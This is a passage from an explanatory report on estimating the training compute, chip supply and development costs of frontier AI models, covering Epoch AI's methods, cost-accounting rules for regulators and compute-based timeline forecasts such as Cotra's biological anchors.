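An average error of 2.2 is respectable for a last resort, but the test covered only models from the same period as the curves. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later, and for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. That rules out most of today's leading models. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the estimates are derived from those scores.

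Video generators have no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because people preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less, and because OpenAI and Google had enough chips.

Developers sometimes make statements that help narrow an estimate. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic told the writer of a published article that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From comments like these, Epoch AI concluded that the model had used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the middle of that range on a log scale.

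The estimate for one model can also depend on the estimate for another. Inflection, another developer, said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 implies 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Inflection-2.5, but Epoch AI recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ because Inflection had reported that much for Inflection-2, a weaker model. Either Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is too low or the 40% figure is imprecise.

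### What the confidence bands mean

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 31). These ranges are 90% intervals, so Epoch expects about one true value in ten to fall outside them. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, their standard deviations are factors of about 2, 4 and 8.

Epoch AI chooses the label based on which inputs it had to assume and how wrong each assumption could be. If the developer has disclosed everything but utilisation, the estimate is still "Confident", since assuming 30% when the truth is 50% would put it off by a factor of only 1.7. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, said they trained it for a week on one V100 but gave no number format. The format could change the estimate fourfold, so the estimate is only "Likely". Estimates that rest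 almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time are usually "Speculative", and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example.

The bands are too coarse to take literally in that last case. A factor of 31 either side of 2.1 × 10²⁵ would mean GPT-4 could have used anything from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for any known model. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI uses different labels, calling the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision" and reserving "speculative" for models such as Claude Opus 4.

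A database entry also has only one label for training compute, number of parameters and size of the training data, and the label describes the least certain of the three. An entry can therefore be labeled "Speculative" because nobody knows the size of the training data, even if its compute figure is fairly good.

### Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. xAI did not publish that number. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, based on what it knew about the resources behind Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up.

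An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so 246 million chip-hours at full speed would give 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilisation of 57%. At the usual 30 to 50% utilisation, the total would be between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶. xAI may have used its chips unusually efficiently or done some of the work in a faster 8-bit format, or the estimate may be somewhat high.

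The chip-hours are the weaker part of the estimate. Epoch AI says they rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". The total is at least physically possible, because xAI had about 200,000 chips of this generation running at its Colossus site in Memphis by February 2025, and that many could provide 246 million chip-hours in 51 days.

Epoch AI used the same chip-hours to estimate the electricity for the run. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplied that by 2.03 for other equipment in the servers, by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and by 0.75 because chips in training average about three-quarters of their peak draw. Multiplying the result by the chip-hours gives 310 gigawatt-hours. If xAI used half as many chip-hours as Epoch AI thinks, the electricity and FLOP estimates would both halve.

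For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, one of the two main inputs is public: the number of chips. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" (the type of chip Nvidia makes), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The article also describes the 100,000 as server racks, which hold 72 chips each, so a reader who relied on that description would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of 72.

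The chips belong to Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, and Epoch AI counts each as about 2.5 H100s. At 30 to 50% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do between 6.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day and would pass the estimate for Grok 4 after 46 to 77 days. To estimate the run's total compute, a forecaster also needs to know how long it lasted. Three months and six months are both plausible, and six months would give twice the total.

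### What has driven growth since 2018?

The table shows how much each factor in the hardware identity contributed to the growth in training compute, based on Epoch AI's fitted trends for models in the top ten by training compute. The range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.34 | 27% |
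| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.43 | 33% |

The shares in the last column are calculated with logarithms because the factors multiply. Growth of 41%, 69% and 53% adds up to 163%, but together the three factors raise compute by 265% a year, to 3.65 times its previous level. The other 102 percentage points come from compounding, and there is no fair way to divide them among the factors by subtraction. The natural logarithms of the three growth multiples (1.41, 1.69 and 1.53) add up to 1.29. Dividing each logarithm by that total gives the factor's share, so more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth.

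The product of the three factors falls short of the 4.17-fold growth a year that Epoch AI measured directly, and over six years the gap compounds to a factor of 2.2. Epoch AI attributed the gap to each trend being based on a different set of models. To check this, it took only the models with data on all three factors, multiplied the factors for each model, and fitted a trend to the results. The trend was 4.27-fold growth a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. Utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year among the few models with an estimate, and including it would have raised the original product to 4.0, but the check closed the gap without it.

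Each factor's share of the growth is fairly stable when the sample changes. Using only the top five models raises the share due to the number of chips from 40% to 48%, and starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from about 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year.

### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

A developer can always buy more chips, at a price, but a longer run has a cost that grows with its length. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best model it can have by a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more days of computing. It also commits the developer to older methods and older chips, and both improve quickly. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress is worth a factor of 3 a year and that chips give 1.35 times more computing per dollar each year, which together make 4.05. A simple version of the trade-off is:

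value of a run of T years ∝ T × 4.05⁻ᵀ

The value is highest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is also 8.6 months. Its 90% range is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithmic progress might be anywhere from 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, a little slower than in the table above, which covers a different set of models. At that rate, the longest runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. The start of that range has passed, so some developers may have reached the limit already.

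Developers can exceed this limit with little loss, though. In the simple formula, a 12-month run is only 6% less valuable than one of the ideal length, 8.6 months. A six-month run is also only 6% less valuable, so going from 6 to 8.6 months adds 43% to the physical compute but very little to the quality of the result. Developers therefore have good reason to stop lengthening runs well before they reach the limit.

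The calculation also assumes that developers keep the training methods they started with. Epoch AI's earlier version included the effect of growing budgets, but Epoch dropped it because developers can now add new chips during a run. If they could also switch to better training methods during a run, longer runs would put them at less of a disadvantage, and the limit on run length would increase.

If training time stopped rising, compute would still grow 2.4-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take 32 months instead of 21, and three years of growth would multiply compute by 14 instead of 49.

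The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, the largest training runs could keep growing 2.4-fold a year while using a roughly constant share of new AI chips. To grow 3.65-fold a year, they would have to use a larger share every year.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, treat that share as a separate factor when forecasting the total compute going into AI, including the compute developers use to run finished models. An earlier analysis had split growth in total compute into the number of chips (1.35-fold a year), the efficiency of each chip (1.65-fold) and the share of the stock that AI developers use (1.5-fold), which together give about 3.4-fold a year. Training compute had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning gave the breakdown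 three times as much weight as this historical trend, a choice they describe as subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold a year.

AI developers cannot use more than 100% of the stock. If they used 20% today and their share grew 1.5-fold a year, they would be using all of it in four years. Growth in their share, like growth in training time, can therefore raise the total only for a limited time.

### How much compute does each developer have?

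If a developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used for a model, an estimator can instead estimate how much compute the developer had. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives such estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

| Developer | Estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% credible interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
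|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 |

A 90% credible interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI calculates it by giving each uncertain input a spread of possible values. A computer picks a value for every input, works out the answer, and repeats this many times. The median answer is the estimate, and the middle 90% of the answers form the interval.

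The chain for OpenAI starts with the company's own statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then makes several adjustments:

- OpenAI appears to have rounded the figure, so it could be off by up to 50 megawatts either way.
- There is a 90% chance that it covers only computing equipment. Otherwise it includes cooling and other overheads, and the estimator has to divide it by something between 1.1 and 1.7.
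- OpenAI's own total might be slightly wrong, by a factor of 0.9 to 1.2.

The resulting power estimate is 1,950 megawatts, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold overall, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters while data centres installed them. The mix matters because a megawatt runs about 690 H100s, while a megawatt of newer Grace Blackwell chips provides as much computing power as about 1,200 H100s.

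The documentation also estimates OpenAI's computing power from its reported cloud spending and the price of renting chips. This method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the other method's 1.74 million. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000 compared with 384,000, but the intervals overlap. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement is good evidence for the estimates, at least for 2025.

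Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing power shows how uncertainties combine, because it multiplies just two quantities. These are 1,377 megawatts of power (992 to 1,889) and an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt (747 to 1,019). On a base-10 log scale, half the width of the first interval is 0.140 and half the width of the second is 0.067. Epoch AI drew the two quantities independently, so the combined half-width is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, or 0.155. That is a factor of 1.43 either way, which matches the published interval. If the two errors had been perfectly correlated, the half-widths would have added directly and the factor would have been 1.61.

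Power accounts for about four-fifths of the variance, so better information on Anthropic's chips would hardly narrow the interval. The power figure comes from a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo puts Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers some possible reasons for the gap, such as Anthropic using cheaper chips or adding most of its capacity late in the year. It also estimates that two Amazon sites were supplying Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, not counting whatever the company rented elsewhere, which is consistent with a total above a million.

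For DeepMind, the hard part is estimating its share of Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s and had 69% of them running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, an average of 46%. This gives DeepMind 5 million × 0.69 × 0.46, or about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Someone who overestimates DeepMind's importance to Google will probably overstate both percentages, so Epoch AI gave the two guesses a correlation of 0.5. For Meta, Epoch AI had to guess a similar split between the company's AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and it calls its range for the lab's share "vibe-sy".

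These intervals are much narrower than the ones for individual models. Even Meta's spans only a factor of 2.7, while a "Confident" estimate for a single model spans a factor of 9. But they don't cover disagreements about what to count. For example, OpenAI's interval leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an earlier version of this work, acknowledged not having a great estimate for each company.

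H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, but running a finished model also depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that includes both, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic.

Some forecasters estimate the compute used to train a model from its developer's total supply. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated on this basis that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, with around 10²⁷ FLOP. If every H100-equivalent in Anthropic's end-of-2025 fleet performed like an H100 at 40% utilisation, the whole fleet could do that in about 25 days. A quarter of the fleet would need a little over three months, and a tenth would need eight months. Anthropic therefore had enough chips for 10²⁷ FLOP, and probably for several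 times more, but its total supply gives little indication of how much it used for Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which reports Greenblatt's guess, notes that 10²⁷ also roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend, and that reliable compute estimates for recent models are hard to find.

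## How is the cost of building an AI model broken down?

Forecasters can convert a model's estimated chip-hours into a cost by putting a price on each hour. The price depends on whether the developer owns or rents its chips, and the total depends on which hours and which people the forecaster includes. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University tried three approaches in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Their dollar figures are old because they cover models released up to the end of 2023, but the methods are still useful.

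### Charging a run for the hardware it uses up

The first approach uses the amortised cost, charging a run only for the value its hardware loses during training, and then adds electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as newer chips offer more computing per dollar. That measure had been improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which cuts an old chip's value by about 28% a year. The formula has two steps:

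start value per chip = purchase cost per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortised cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

The second step uses the 8,760 hours in a year to convert chip-hours into chip-years. The 0.322 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10, and is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value when the run starts. Over a full year the chip loses only 28% of its value, because it has less value left to lose as time passes. The formula therefore slightly overestimates the cost of very long runs.

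BLOOM, a language model that a large research collaboration released in 2022, makes a good example because its developers published the chip-hours: 1,161,261 on Nvidia's A100. The calculation goes like this:

- An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $30,600 per chip.
- Training began in March 2022, about 1.6 years after buyers could get the chip. Its value had fallen to 60% of the purchase cost, or about $18,400.
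- The run used 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760, or about 133 chip-years.
- Multiplying $18,400 by 133 and by 0.322 gives about $790,000.

Electricity made up 9% of the total cost for the average model. Adding electricity at that share would bring BLOOM's total to about $860,000. Cottier and colleagues give $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another.

The estimated hardware cost is not very sensitive to the depreciation rate. For BLOOM, it falls by 17% with a rate of 0.10 instead of 0.14, and rises by 11% with a rate of 0.18. At a faster rate, the run uses up a larger share of the chip's value, but the chip was also worth less when the run began, so these effects partly cancel.

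The purchase cost is harder to estimate for Google's chips, called TPUs, because Google doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the 2021 version cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that an equivalent Nvidia chip would sell for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200, as the purchase cost. They think their amortised cost estimates are usually within a factor of three or four of the truth for models trained on Nvidia-type chips and a factor of five for models trained on TPUs.

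### Renting the same chips

The second approach multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. For BLOOM, this gives $1.99 million, or about $1.71 per chip-hour, compared with about 70 cents under the first approach. Across all the models, rental costs were about twice as high on average.

Part of the gap arises because a rental price has to cover the provider's buildings, staff and the hours when nobody is renting the chips, plus a profit. The amortised method leaves out buildings, data-centre staff and interest on loans. It also counts the cost of chips only while they are training the model, which excludes idle time. These omissions could be large. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre typically costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and servers account for only 60% of the total cost of owning it.

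The rest of the gap comes from published cloud prices, which few large customers pay. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that the real price could be well below the published one. They used the three-year commitment price as the closest approximation, even for developers who might have committed for less time.

The rental and amortised methods could be checked on only two models, because few developers publish both their chip use and their costs. The grant for the whole BLOOM project was €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which implies that the run cost about $1.2 million. That is more than the amortised estimate and less than the rental estimate. For OPT-175B, a Meta model, the developers' log recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate was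 $0.7 million, so both were too low, the amortised one by much more.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models because it reflects the lower prices that large developers pay and can be split into components. The choice of method hardly affects the trend. The cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year by the amortised method and 2.5-fold by the other method, because the two estimates differ by a roughly constant factor of two, which doesn't change the growth rate.

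The price of a rented chip can also depend on the contract. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When customer demand exceeded that capacity in 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which it said costs significantly more than its long-term deals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Someone who knows how many chip-hours an Anthropic model used would still need to know which contract supplied them to estimate the cost.

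### Adding experiments and staff

The third approach covers the cost of a model's whole development, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

To include experiments, one cost estimate multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. This range was based on a few older projects. For example, OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run, and smaller versions of BLOOM took about 63% of that project's compute.

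The estimated staff cost is the number of contributors multiplied by the share of working time each spent on the model, their yearly pay and the length of the project. GPT-4's technical report lists 284 contributors. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much time each one spent, so the estimate uses a range of 5% to 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. Pay, including company shares, ranges from $210,000 to $690,000 a year.

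| Component | Share of development cost | Share if staff received no company shares |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Staff account for 49% of the cost of Gemini Ultra, which Cottier and colleagues think is unusually high. Google listed 941 contributors, and its TPUs cost it less than buying chips would, so hardware is a smaller share of the total. Cottier and colleagues also warn against applying any of these percentages to later models.

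### How much the definition changes the answer

All the estimates for GPT-4 in this table come from the same study, apart from the third, which follows from its hardware shares.

| What the estimate includes | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware value and electricity used by the final run | $40 million |
| Hardware value used by experiments and the final run | $90 million |
| The same, plus staff and electricity | roughly $140–190 million |
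| Buying all the hardware | $800 million |

The largest figure is 20 times the smallest. For a model trained on Nvidia chips, the most uncertain inputs are the price of the chips, which Cottier and colleagues expect to know within a factor of two, and the chip-hours, which they expect to know within a factor of three. Getting one of these inputs badly wrong may still cause a smaller error than estimating the wrong cost.

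A company wondering whether it can afford to compete needs to know the purchase cost, because it must pay for the chips, or find someone who will, before it trains anything. The amortised cost is better for estimating whether a model will earn back what its developer spent on it.

Total research spending seems to exceed the cost of the final training run by more than the 2024 multiplier allows. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared figures for three companies. OpenAI's figure came from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed theirs before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

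| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest of the money went on things like trial runs, machine-generated training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. With Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier of 2.2, the final run would be 45% of compute, and even with their highest, 4, it would be 25%. But the multiplier covers the work towards one model, while Denain and Wu count everything a company spent on research compute in a year.

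The research totals for the Chinese companies come from their accounts, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They converted each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The cost is 4.7 times as high with the least favourable pair of values as with the most favourable. In each simulated outcome, they used the same utilisation and price for all the models because they expected errors in these values to be shared across models.

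MiniMax's share is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to 12.2%. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, at 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage about three times as expensive and raise the share of spending on final runs. Z.ai's accounts cover only computing that the company bought from others, so adding its own hardware would raise the research total and lower the share.

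Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what already works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and with three companies and such wide error ranges, Denain and Wu drew no conclusion. Their main finding, that final runs made up less than half the spending, is more certain. To reach half, final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax and four to five times the estimate at the other two companies.

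### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. It said in the technical report that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a total cost of $5.576 million. Pre-training accounted for $5.328 million, extending the length of text the model could handle for $0.238 million, and post-training for $0.01 million.

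DeepSeek also said that the figure excluded earlier research, and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Many people still repeated it as the cost of creating V3. The calculation itself is sound. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the range Denain and Wu used, the same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

Changing which costs are counted has a much bigger effect. Applying Cottier and colleagues' median multiplier for experiments would raise the compute bill to about $12 million. If final training runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. Some of that would be for models other than V3, and it would still exclude staff. Buying the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used, with servers and networking, would have cost around $140 million at the H100's release price.

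Comparisons with American companies go wrong in the same way. V3 looks about 900 times cheaper than OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024, but only 86 times cheaper than the $480 million OpenAI spent on final runs, which covers several models. A fair comparison would use the cost of one OpenAI run of similar size, at the same hourly price.

### Rules for what to count

Definitions of cost also matter to regulators, because some laws apply only to models above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer near a threshold has a reason to use the narrowest definition it can.

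Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that went into the final system, including work that turned out to be unnecessary.
2. Leave out free, openly available resources, such as another developer's published model.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data.
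4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first rule is the most contentious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published narrower guidelines in 2024. They let a developer train a small model cheaply on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, a technique called distillation, without counting the teacher. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines counted both teachers and data preparation. Casper and colleagues particularly want regulators to close the distillation loophole.

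Post-training a model on a teacher model's answers can look almost free if the teacher's cost is counted elsewhere. For example, DeepSeek reportedly made DeepSeek-V3 partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, but V3's quoted cost excluded R1's training. DeepSeek released R1 a few weeks after V3 and built it on V3's own pre-trained version, so the teacher must have been an earlier form of R1.

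The second rule needs an exception for a developer's own releases. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, call it an open resource, and exclude most of the cost. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer released in, say, the six months before the project began.

Separate thresholds for cost and compute are useful because a developer can trade one for the other. For example, it can pay people to write data, which is expensive but uses no compute, or generate the data with a model, which is cheap but uses a lot. A developer close to one threshold could switch data sources, but would then be more likely to reach the other threshold.

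Two boundaries remain awkward under these rules. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from development, so their count would miss the 29 to 49% of costs that Cottier and colleagues attribute to staff. They also don't settle how to count basic research used in many models. Including all of it in every model's cost would count it several times, but leaving it out would omit most of the $5 billion in OpenAI's case. They accept that some cases will be unclear and rely on the itemised reports to show each developer's choices.

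### What companies were spending in 2026

Newer figures mostly describe whole companies. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (Awesome Capital, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that compute made up 57 to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to staff and other expenses. These percentages aren't comparable with the 2024 shares for single models, because they include the cost of serving customers.

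Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, of which $6.8 billion was compute. The total is the sum of the $4.5 billion in revenue and the $5.2 billion loss that Anthropic projected, according to press reports.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in late 2026 can be used to check the $6.8 billion compute estimate for 2025. Compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies about $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which leaves $2.4 billion of the estimate for the last quarter. This is a plausible increase from about $2 billion in the third quarter.

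The same arithmetic gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, with nearly $10 billion of it in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, and its compute spending has grown about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). OpenAI still spends more, with about $50 billion committed to compute for 2026, by Epoch AI's count. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, uses press reports of OpenAI's accounts to put its total 2025 costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft.

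The filings also partly break down Anthropic's compute spending. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs all of this work on shared hardware and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

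The cost of any particular Claude model is still a guess. If final runs took the same share as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, Anthropic would have spent between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion on them in those six months, spread over every model it was preparing to release. But the $5.93 billion includes staff using Claude for ordinary work, and the shares come from earlier years and, in two cases, much smaller companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed measuring and publishing how AI developers allocate their compute, along with a snapshot of its own allocation.

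## How do timeline models turn these factors into a date?

A timeline model forecasts when AI will reach some level of ability. The simplest ones rest on a single division. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute the future system will need, works out how far today's largest training runs fall short, and divides that gap by the speed at which it is closing. Compute grows by multiplication, so the division uses orders of magnitude:

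years to wait = log₁₀(required ÷ available effective compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If the future system needs a million times more effective compute than today's largest run, the gap is six orders of magnitude. Growth of 5× a year closes 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes 6 ÷ 0.70, or about 8.6 years.

The growth rate has to be in the same units as the gap. Physical compute in frontier training runs has grown roughly fivefold a year. If algorithmic progress contributes another factor of 3 a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the same gap closes in 5.1 years. A forecaster who measured the gap in effective compute but the growth in physical compute would get a date more than three years too late.

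Nobody knows either input exactly, so forecasters use a range for each. This table shows the wait in years for three gap sizes and three growth rates.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 8.0 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median wait is still 8.6 years, but the waits range from 4 to 20 years. The longest is 11.5 years above the median and the shortest only 4.6 years below it, because slow growth lengthens the wait more than fast growth shortens it. A full model uses thousands of random draws instead of nine combinations, and calculates the share of draws in which the system has arrived by each year.

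Growth may not stay constant either. If it were 5× a year for four years and then fell to 2× because developers ran out of money or chips, closing the gap of six orders of magnitude would take 14.6 years. If AI systems sped up research, so that each year closed 20% more of the gap than the year before, it would take about 5.5 years. Much of the disagreement between timeline models is about which of these is more likely, and the rest is mostly about the size of the gap.

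### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Sarma and colleagues, the most influential model of this kind came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has built such a system, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the human brain, the only thing known to have produced general intelligence, as a guide to how much compute training one might take.

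There is no single way to count the compute that "trained" a brain, so she used six hypotheses, which she called anchors:

- **Lifetime:** the computing a human brain does while it matures.
- **Evolution:** all the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons.
- **Genome:** the compute to train a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- **Neural network, with a short, medium or long horizon:** the compute to train a scaled-up version of 2020's models that does roughly as much arithmetic per second as a brain. This counts as three anchors.

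Cotra put most of her weight on the three neural network anchors. She calculated them with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is one second of experience for a model running at human speed. H is the horizon length, roughly how much experience the model needs to get one useful lesson. P is the number of parameters. The expression in brackets is the number of lessons needed, which grows with P at a rate set by the constants K and α.

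She put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought the model designs of 2020 were less sophisticated than the brain's. To get from F to P, she reasoned that a model typically performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter at each step, and that it would need 0.1 to 10 steps a second to work at human speed. She based the second range on how often each synapse in the brain fires (about 0.1 to 2 times a second), how fast people speak (about 2.5 words a second) and read (about 4), and the speed needed to match the fastest human reactions (about 10 steps a second). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so P could be from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

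The assumed horizon length can account for nearly the whole range of Cotra's medians, which run from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. As a rough calculation, suppose the model needs one lesson per parameter, a simpler rule than Cotra's. Training then takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with a horizon of one second, and about 10³⁸ FLOP with a horizon of one year (about 32 million seconds).

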